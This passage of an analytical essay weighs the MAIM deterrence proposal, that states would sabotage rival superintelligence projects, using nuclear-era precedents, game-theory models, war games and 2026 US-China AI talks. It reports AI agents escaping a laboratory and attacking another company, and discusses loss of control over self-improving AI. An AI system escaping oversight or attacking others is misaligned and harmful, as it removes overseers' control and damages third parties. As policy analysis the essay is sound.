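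The strikes also made Iran's program harder to monitor, as the raid on Osirak had done with Iraq's. This is a problem for MAIM, whose proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will lead to inspections. Force did eventually lead to thorough inspections in Iraq, but only after Iraq had lost a war.

These cases are better evidence about delay than about deterrence. Syria built its reactor although Israel had already bombed Iraq's, and Iran kept enriching uranium through years of Israeli threats. But Libya gave up a secret nuclear program in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, though it also wanted relief from sanctions and had been negotiating for some time. Nobody can count the governments that decided against a nuclear program for fear of an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja could also reply that MAIM only has to gain some years, as several of these attacks arguably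 did.

A more serious difficulty is that the United States, China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have.

### The attack on China that never came

In the early 1960s American officials discussed bombing or sabotaging China's nuclear facilities. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting against China. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

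They also misjudged how much time they had. In an intelligence estimate of August 1964, analysts noted that the Chinese test site was nearly ready, but they expected no test before the end of the year because they thought China lacked the nuclear material. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, using uranium from a plant that the analysts had seen but had not believed was producing yet.

The United States did not attack China's nuclear program even when it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials asked American diplomats how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either. MAIM's proponents can argue that superintelligence would be far more dangerous than a few Chinese bombs, which may be true, but governments will have to believe it before they act.

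### Why states fight over power they don't yet have

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why governments fight when war is so expensive that they should nearly always be able to find a settlement both prefer. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. A war now would cost each of them 100 and give the winner everything. The established power has a 60 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 500 to it and 300 to its rival. Both would do better with any settlement that gives the established power between 500 and 700 and its rival the rest.

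One reason they might fight anyway, according to Fearon, is that a growing power can't commit itself to being generous later. Suppose the established power's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent next year. A war then would be worth only 80 to it (20 percent of the remaining 900, minus the cost of fighting), so the rival would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the rival gives up all of this year's 100, the established power can count on only 180, so it does better to fight now for 500. A preventive attack makes sense when it is worth more than everything the rising state can hand over now plus the worst terms it could impose later. If the rising state is about to gain a strategic monopoly, those later terms may be worth nothing to the established power.

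Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most sudden shifts in military power come from a decision to build something, so a state can avoid a preventive war by not building it. If its rival can see the decision clearly and would attack, the state holds back. If an attack would hurt the rival more than the shift in power would, the state builds openly. Neither case leads to war. The danger comes from projects that a rival might fail to see. A state may then hope to finish in secret, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without proof.

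A simplified version of their argument fits the earlier notation. A secret project is worth *B* if it succeeds, costs *C*, and brings further harm *K* if the rival attacks. Let *v* be the chance that the rival discovers it in time, and assume that an attack always stops it. If the rival attacks only what it discovers, building the project is worth

(1 − *v*)*B* − *vK* − *C*

The state holds back when this is zero or less, that is, when *v* is at least (*B* − *C*)/(*B* + *K*). If *B* is 100, *C* is 10 and *K* is 50, the rival needs at least a 60 percent chance of discovering the project to deter the state.

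Below that, neither side has a safe fixed policy. Suppose the project would harm the rival by 100 and attacking it would harm the rival by 30. The rival should then attack, even without evidence, whenever it puts the chance of a hidden project above 30 percent. If the state always built, the rival would always attack, which would make building pointless. Each side therefore does best by being unpredictable, like a penalty kicker and a goalkeeper. The table gives the odds at which neither can do better by changing its behavior.

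| Chance of discovering a real project | State builds | Rival attacks a real project | Rival attacks a state that has built nothing | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 50% | 46% | 37% | 32% | 9% |
| 20% | 35% | 31% | 56% | 4% |

At 20 percent, the state builds less often than at 50 percent because the rival attacks so readily that a hidden project rarely survives. Nearly two-thirds of the attacks then hit a state that has built nothing. The number of real recursions here depends on how likely the state thinks it is to get caught, whereas it was fixed in the earlier example of intelligence alarms. A modest improvement in visibility can eliminate wars that would otherwise be frequent.

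The model gives less support to some of the proponents' advice. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack. If that reduces the attacker's own losses from 30 to 10 while the chance of discovery stays at 50 percent, the state builds only 18 percent of the time, but the rival attacks an innocent state 49 percent of the time instead of 32. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more often it will hit a state that is not arming. Covert sabotage may also do too little damage to deter. If it stops the project but causes no further harm, *K* is zero, and the rival needs a 90 percent chance of discovery to make the state hold back.

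Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. US intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors returned to Iraq the following month, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

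Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons, so he had trouble proving that he didn't. Inspections can prevent a mistaken attack only if the government planning it is willing to believe the results. An American president who suspected a recursion in China would have similar reasons to doubt them, since inspectors who found nothing at one data center would still know little about the others.

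AI may be worse than nuclear technology in this respect. In the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Checking that a country had no military AI would therefore require inspecting much of its economy. Kreps argues in her chapter that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, objects that speed leads developers to take less care over safety. Debs and Monteiro's argument supports the transparency in Kreps's proposal, but not the speed. A faster race would shorten the period in which a mistaken attack could happen, but it would also leave states less time to check whether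 an alarm was false.

In the RAND model in which both countries choose sabotage, adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the chance of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable.

### What players do

War games are a poor substitute for evidence about real governments, but they put people in the position MAIM describes. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials or companies, and organizers work out the consequences of each decision.

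In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis describes two such exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both down but stopped neither, and Abecassis calls the result stable. He had not come across a game in which even unrestricted espionage, hacking or missile strikes could stop AI development. He warns that the sample is limited but doesn't say how many games it includes.

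These war games are weak evidence about vulnerability, because whether sabotage succeeds in them depends heavily on what their designers think about data centers and hackers. They are somewhat better evidence about behavior. People playing rival powers resort to sabotage without much prompting, as MAIM's proponents say rivals would. But for the standoff to hold, the expectation of being sabotaged must also make rivals stop racing, and in the games it doesn't seem to.

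RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis for the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a version in which all the participants faced the same scenario, but those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Their assumptions about the technology therefore seem to have mattered a good deal.

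An earlier experiment found no such effect. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in 2023. The games varied how much players knew about a rival's AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. But in those games AI was a military tool that might speed up decisions or weapons, and players who see AI as one more piece of equipment have little reason to start a war over it. The two results are compatible if people turn aggressive only when they think AI will decide the whole contest.

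*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, recommends an exercise much closer to the question, which would test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The paper's author, Jacob Stokes, thinks that if China got close to AGI first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centers. Officials would first have to work out which sites to hit and with what weapons. The recommendation suggests that Stokes doesn't think the government has done this yet, and it would be hard to make a threat credible without a plan for carrying it out.

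### What leaders seem to believe

How leaders would behave in a real crisis depends on what they think AGI would do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive attacks more or less likely. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that the risk is high if leaders expect "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", and higher still if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first.

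That is nearly a list of what MAIM's proponents want officials to understand. *Import AI* describes how this traps people who advise governments, since telling leaders how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely. As Mueller warned, leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that Fearon considers unrealistic.

China's leaders do not appear to have that fear now. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts don't expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They also think open models, though less powerful, could win China lasting influence as other countries build on them. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

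American leaders sound more alarmed about losing, but they also think they are winning. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). His administration now uses "SI", short for super intelligence, to mean artificial intelligence in general, including systems that already exist. So although the remark sounds like a belief in a strategic monopoly, Trump might have meant only that the country with the best AI will be richer and stronger.

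American and Chinese decisions about chips don't suggest that either government expects to be overpowered soon. The United States still lets Nvidia sell China its H200, a second-tier AI chip, under license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, says that China has ordered few of them because it is trying to develop its own chips, and that it is probably many years behind. If China's government expected an American superintelligence within two years, it would presumably buy every chip it could get. It may instead be planning for a long contest, in which depending on American suppliers would be the greater danger. Bessent has an interest in making American policy look successful, so his account warrants some caution.

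Neither the United States nor China is behaving as though it accepted all of MAIM. If the United States did, it would worry about frightening China with its lead and would try to reassure it. Instead, Bessent says, "We must stay ahead." The United States also seems dissatisfied with what it can see, if CNAS is right to recommend a better way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the capabilities of the leading systems. It is harder to judge what the two governments believe about vulnerability, because each may have agents and ready-to-use malware in the other's laboratories and data centers, and would keep both secret.

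### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. On 21 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges, held alongside trade negotiations. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a few days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November.

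In November, Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack ordered by the other. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese companies, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, though Beijing would have to believe it. Testing before release would do less to stabilize the standoff, because a laboratory whose AI was recursively improving itself would not need to release anything.

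Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In Xinhua's broader version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

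If both governments keep to it, the agreement would rule out letting an AI detect a recursion and launch the attack itself, which is one possible response to a very fast takeoff. A person would have to approve any major strike, which would slow the response but give someone a chance to question the alarm. Even so, human approval could become little more than a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

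The rivalry continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Trump said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

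Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the original MAIM paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay three days after the summit. VOA reports that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and that he called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". Neither leader at the summit has publicly committed his country to stopping short of a recursion.

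Washington and Beijing have started talking without any public threat of sabotage, so the threats that Hendrycks and Khoja were counting on are evidently not necessary for a first step. But a warning channel and an unwritten promise require little sacrifice from either side. Allowing inspectors into each other's data centers would require far more, and the two governments have not announced any such inspections.

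## Can all the premises hold at once?

Visibility, vulnerability, moderate takeoff speed and small leads could each be realistic but still be hard to combine, because some conditions that support one premise weaken another. Good security keeps terrorists out of a laboratory, but it also hinders a rival's saboteurs. A slow takeoff gives the rival more time to act, but it also reduces the rival's reason to act.

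### Locks and bunkers

Barnett and Scher ask whether AI projects will be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that security good enough to stop terrorists will still be too weak to stop rival states, because they think no American company could realistically secure itself against a superpower. They also think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival state stealing it, since nobody can withdraw a published model.

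That is a reasonable answer for the first few attacks. Barnett and Scher doubt it would last, because each side may repair the weaknesses its rival has used until hardly any are left. They wonder whether countries could instead build up the means of sabotage together, in some palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". One such version would be a joint off-switch, which would give a single foreign government a way to stop the project without making the building easier for terrorists to break into. But the owner would have to agree to it, so it can't support a standoff that is supposed to work before there is any agreement.

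A state exposed to sabotage also has a reason to hide and harden its projects. In the earlier example, hardening and a threat of retaliation together raised the value of racing from just below zero to 20. The proponents reply that hardening is slow, expensive and visible, and reveals the state's intentions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify another obstacle to hardening. Extreme security against spies would probably mean gathering the whole project in one place, where a single military attack could destroy it. Dispersing the project protects it from missiles, but then every site has its own staff to vet and network to defend.

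Partial hardening might be worse than either extreme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favors deterrence over a race but warns that better monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects came to resist both hackers and other sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power. A developer could bring this about unintentionally, by installing good intrusion-detection software.

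Barnett and Scher suggest agreeing early on some measures, such as a ban on data centers in bunkers or submarines and a register of where all AI chips are. A government gives up little by promising not to build secret sites before it has any, but much more once it has moved half its chips underground.

### The transparency circle

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this circular because a state needs inspections before it can credibly threaten to attack a recursion.

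Abecassis sees one way out, which is for a state to demand inspections by threatening something other than the suspicious project, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI. Beijing could say it would disrupt American shipping until inspectors were let in, without needing to know what any laboratory was doing. He calls this kind of blackmail apparently unprecedented. States would resist it, and a state that forced inspections would have good reason to distrust their findings.

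Hendrycks and Khoja would start instead with what states can do alone. Spying and hacking give a state some visibility and leverage, which together may be enough to get a first, modest inspection. That inspection makes the next threat more credible. This avoids the circle if espionage works well at the start. The approach works less well for the United States if Arnold is right that Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones.

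A rival could also make the refusal of an inspection its red line, since it can see a refusal without seeing inside the building. A refusal is stronger evidence of a hidden recursion when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose that 5 percent of large sites are hiding a recursion and that their owners refuse inspections 80 percent of the time. If innocent owners also refuse 20 percent of the time, to protect trade secrets, only about 17 percent of refusals come from sites hiding a recursion. If more discreet inspections cut innocent refusals to 2 percent, that figure rises to about 68 percent. By making inspections more discreet, the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for would make the threat more credible even at sites that never let them in.

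Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspections than most writers on the subject. They start from work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to endanger the monitored state. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would fail for this reason, since AI's civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out by its size, and that nothing else in the economy would depend on it yet. A state could keep the project separate from the computers that run its military AI, so inspectors would learn little else.

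They concede that this would change if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power. A recursion on existing chips would be a problem even sooner, because ten thousand AI researchers running on last year's servers are harder to distinguish from ordinary business than the largest new data center in a country.

### Slow enough to answer, fast enough to frighten

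Gradual AI progress gives a rival the time it needs to respond, but it also makes a decisive advantage less likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that if each advance in AI brought only a modest military gain, other states could keep up with their own projects, or would see the danger coming and intervene long before it fully developed. They think the first state to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only if its military power jumped suddenly.

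In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and his co-authors think a government might risk war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, especially if the rival's AIs were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

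The evidence most likely to persuade a cabinet would therefore come when the project was already accelerating, and perhaps too late. The proponents' best reply is that a recursion changes how research is done as well as how fast it goes. A state could treat the handover of research to AIs as the warning sign, whatever had happened to capabilities by then, and Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that it would still have months or years to act. But leaders would have to order an attack because of a change in how a laboratory was organized, and their willingness to do so would probably depend on how frightened they already were.

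### A model of the window

A small model with four quantities can illustrate when a rival has both a reason and enough time to act. The numbers are invented, and the model is not a published result.

- *L* is the leader's lead, in months.
- *a* is the factor by which a recursion speeds up progress.
- *G* is the gap that would be decisive, in months of progress at today's pace.
- *W* is the rival's response time in months, counted from the start of the leader's recursion.

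Takeoff speed affects *a*, and the size of the lead affects *L*. Visibility and vulnerability both affect *W*, because a rival that sees more and can strike more easily responds sooner.

The leader starts a recursion, and the rival starts its own *L* months later with the same speedup. Until then the gap after *t* months is *L* + (*a* − 1)*t*, as in the earlier section on leads, and afterwards it stays at *aL*. The gap becomes decisive at

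*t*\* = (*G* − *L*)/(*a* − 1)

If *t*\* is later than *L*, the rival's own recursion stops the gap from growing before it becomes decisive, so the rival has no reason to attack, at least if domination is all it fears. If *t*\* is no later than *W*, the rival can't act in time. The rival therefore has both a motive and an opportunity only if *t*\* falls after *W* and no later than *L*, which requires *W* to be shorter than *L*.

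With a four-month lead, a tenfold speedup and a two-month response time, all the premises can hold only if the decisive gap is more than 22 months and at most 40. The leader would reach a 15-month gap in about five weeks, before the rival could respond, and would never reach a 60-month gap. With a five-month response time, the gap would have to be more than 49 months and at most 40, which is impossible.

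| Lead (*L*) | Speedup (*a*) | Response time (*W*) | Decisive gaps for which the rival has both motive and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 | 2 months | More than 22 months, up to 40 |
| 4 months | 10 | 5 months | None |
| 8 months | 10 | 5 months | More than 53 months, up to 80 |
| 2 months | 10 | 1 month | More than 11 months, up to 20 |
| 4 months | 3 | 2 months | More than 8 months, up to 12 |

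A smaller lead gives the rival less time to respond. The earlier estimates of response time ran from nine days to thirteen months, and most of that range is too slow if the lead is four months. A four-month lead also leaves little time to demand an inspection, try covert sabotage first and wait for an answer, which is how the proponents hope to keep the standoff safe.

They could reply that a small lead also makes a decisive gap less likely. With a lead of one month and a tenfold speedup, the gap never exceeds ten months, which might not be enough for anyone to dominate the others. But then MAIM would not be needed as a defense against domination.

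### Loosening the assumptions

The requirement that *W* be shorter than *L* depends on the rival starting its own recursion on time and running it just as fast. If the rival has fewer chips and gets only a fivefold speedup, the gap still grows by five months of progress every month after the rival's recursion begins. A four-month lead, which could not produce a decisive gap of 50 months before, now produces one after six months. A rival that needs five months to respond then has a motive and just enough time. The same is true of a rival that never starts a recursion, because the gap keeps growing.

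Fear of losing control loosens the requirement further. Suppose superintelligence is 60 months away at today's pace, so a tenfold recursion would reach it in six. A rival that thinks the recursion could kill everyone has a reason to stop it however small the gap is, and six months to do so. This is the proponents' best answer to the model, because it works even when the leading states are almost level. But it does not fit a rival that plans to start its own recursion four months later, since that rival apparently thinks the danger is acceptable. The motive is most convincing in a state that would not run a recursion itself.

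Stealing the leader's model gives a rival more time. If the decisive gap is 30 months, a leader with a four-month lead and a tenfold speedup reaches it in just under three months. If the rival steals the latest model at the end of the second month and immediately uses it to start its own recursion, the theft closes the gap, and an equal speedup keeps it closed. If the rival's speedup is only fivefold, the leader reaches the decisive gap at the end of the eighth month.

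A gradual acceleration helps much more than theft, at least in theory. On the path calculated earlier from Chan and colleagues' figures, a rival four and a half months behind falls 20 months behind in progress only at about month seventeen. If a gap of that size were decisive, even a rival that took thirteen months to respond would be in time. But if disabling the project took four months, the rival's leaders would have to give the order by month thirteen, when the gap was still only about nine months, and so start a conflict with a nuclear power based on a forecast.

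States can also change the timing by reacting earlier. If a rival with a response time of five months reacts to a warning sign three months before the recursion would begin, only two of the five months fall within the recursion, and the decisive gap can again be anything from just over 22 months to 40. But the rival would be deciding to attack a project that had not yet begun the recursion and might never do so.

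Barnett and Scher discuss lengthening the "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Countries could dismantle data centers and chip factories, much as they scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If they already had AIs able to automate AI research, they might have to delete them and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher expect the deletion to be difficult to verify. It would be far harder to prove than the scrapping of a battleship, because a copy of a very large model fits on a portable drive.

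Inspectors could shorten the response. If the five months consist of two to detect the recursion, one to decide and two to disable the project, inspectors at the site might notice the change within a week and bring the total down to a little over three months. The rival would then have a motive and enough time if the decisive gap were between about 33 and 40 months. The rival's leaders could widen this narrow range by agreeing in advance on what would count as proof, so that they could decide sooner. The leader could expel the inspectors before starting the recursion, but the expulsion would itself alarm the rival.

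### After the attack

So far the only question has been whether the rival acts in time, but what happens afterwards also matters. Suppose the lead is again four months and the speedup tenfold, and that a gap of 30 months is decisive. The rival disables the leader's project two months into the recursion, when the gap is 22 months, and repairs take six months.

If the rival then starts its own recursion in month four, it catches up with the leader in month six. By month eight, when the repairs are finished, it is ahead by 20 months of progress. If the repairs had taken more than seven months, the rival would have gained a decisive gap of its own. The former leader can work this out on the day of the attack, so it now has the same reason to sabotage the rival that the rival had to sabotage it.

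If the rival respects the red line and keeps to ordinary research, it alarms nobody but hardly catches up. In month eight it is still 16 months behind. If the leader resumes its recursion then, it reaches a decisive gap in less than seven weeks, too soon for the rival's usual two-month response. The rival would have to begin its second attack before the recursion restarted. It could avoid this only by keeping the leader's project closed for more than ten months, until the gap fell below 12 months, or by persuading the leader not to try again.

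The attack therefore brings stability only if both states then hold back. The leader must not resume its recursion, and the rival must not use the delay to win. Each needs assurance from the other just after one of them has attacked. Fearon's account of preventive war explains why a promise of future restraint from the side that has moved ahead would not be very convincing.

Repeated sabotage might still slow everyone down. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that mutual deterrence will slow both sides' development, and the war games Abecassis describes went roughly that way. If each attack delays its victim by six months and the sides take turns, both lose six months per exchange and neither stays ahead for long. But Katzke and Futerman cite another war game, about a race to radically transformative AI, in which the states that were behind regularly went to war with the leader. A slowdown maintained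 by sabotage is stable only while both governments are willing to respond with more sabotage rather than war.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the assumptions behind the argument for an American race to superintelligence count against racing. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not argue for sabotage.

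If so, an American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia, and they might risk a war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then they aren't racing and America has no reason to race either. America might hide its progress, which they think is unlikely to work. Or China might believe it could win, but only if the race were so close that America had no time to spare for safety. They also argue that China can keep up if it can steal the American research, and may attack if it can't.

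Superintelligence poses other dangers besides war. To overwhelm every other army and AI system, it would have to improve extremely quickly, and people would be most likely to lose control of it while it did. Even if they kept control, a few officials or executives would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would probably not survive that.

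In the model, a larger speedup opens a decisive gap sooner and gives the rival less time to respond, but it also gives the leader less time to keep its own AI under control.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This is why they say verification could work even if it is far from perfect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

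Some of MAIM's critics draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the payoff from superintelligence is so large that racing is always worth the risk. On this view MAIM has no peaceful equilibrium, because whenever both sides choose peace, at least one would want to change its choice. A state that breaks the peace under MAD can expect to be destroyed, whereas under MAIM it faces some chance of a delay and may still get the payoff.

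These positions disagree mainly about how much a state gets by racing alone. In the example, mutual restraint can last if that payoff is below 10. If it is higher, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 20 and losing control is worth −100. Racing alone is then worth 8 if the chance of losing control is 10 percent, so restraint can last, but 14 if the chance is 5 percent, so restraint collapses. A modest disagreement about how safe the technology is can therefore decide whether restraint lasts.

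Sabotage could help in the second case. If it works half the time and leaves the racing state with nothing, the expected payoff from racing alone falls from 14 to 7, and holding back is again the better response to a rival that holds back. This answers the jackpot objection if the jackpot is finite. If the prize were infinite, no penalty could outweigh it, but any risk would also be justified to stop a rival from winning it, so assuming an infinite prize doesn't help much in predicting what governments would do.

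Each side's expectations of the other also matter. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build. But if the threat of sabotage cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 8 percent, the United States would be safer holding back. MAIM could therefore support the trust that Katzke and Futerman want. Their own view is close to MAIM without the preparations for sabotage, because they do not expect a treaty to need military enforcement and say that awareness of a race's dangers, including the prospect of war, might be enough to enforce one.

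### Threats that only might work

Governments would not know any of the model's quantities precisely, and the proponents regard some ambiguity as useful. A leader might hold back because sabotage could come in time, even if nobody was sure it would.

Uncertainty gives the rival a motive to attack in a wider range of cases. Suppose it can respond in two months and thinks the decisive gap is equally likely to be 15, 30 or 60 months. With a four-month lead and a tenfold speedup, an attack would come too late in the first case, succeed in the second and be unnecessary in the third. If the rival would lose 100 by being dominated and 30 by attacking, as in the earlier example of preventive war, a one-in-three chance of preventing domination is just enough to justify the attack.

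Sabotage here is not enough to deter the leader. It reduces the number of cases in which the leader gets its decisive gap from two of the three to one. In the original example, racing was worth 40 without interference. Halving the chance of success reduces that to 15, so the state still races. Sabotage would have to prevent four-fifths of the state's successes to reduce the value of racing to zero.

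Uncertainty about the decisive gap or the speedup also doesn't help a rival whose response takes longer than the leader's lead. With a four-month lead and a five-month response, the attack is too late or unnecessary for every value of *G* and *a*. The leader's uncertainty about the response time could help the rival, though. An American laboratory can't be sure whether China would need five months or already has malware in its cooling system. If the laboratory thinks two months and five months are equally likely, and the decisive gap is 30 months, it expects a 50% chance that sabotage arrives in time, and racing is again worth 15.

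Adding a 15 percent chance of a war with a payoff of −100 for the leader brings the value down to zero. Nuclear strategists have long argued that a state can deter a rival by creating a risk of a war that neither side wants or fully controls. This risk builds from the first hostile step, so it is not subject to the same deadline as sabotage. Rendall and colleagues point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as a place where an AI race could turn an existing dispute into war. American leaders could expect that danger to grow while they raced, even if China never found the right data center to attack.

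A leader deterred by the risk of war is responding mainly to the threat of punishment, while MAIM was supposed to rely on denial. The rival runs the same risk, so it must care enough about the outcome to accept that risk. It must also remain able to fight. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals would survive an opponent's superintelligence, the threat of war can still deter the leader, but the rival has less reason to make it. If he is wrong, the threat stops deterring the leader once it has its monopoly.

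Abecassis notes that the deep uncertainty about AI could make leaders cautious or make them assume the worst. A government will probably not gamble on a recursion that might start a war if it expects to be safe waiting, but if it expects its rival to win within a year, it may attack on weak evidence or start a recursion of its own. What it expects depends heavily on what it can see of its rival, and in a fast race between two states only four months apart, it might have to decide before its spies could tell it much.
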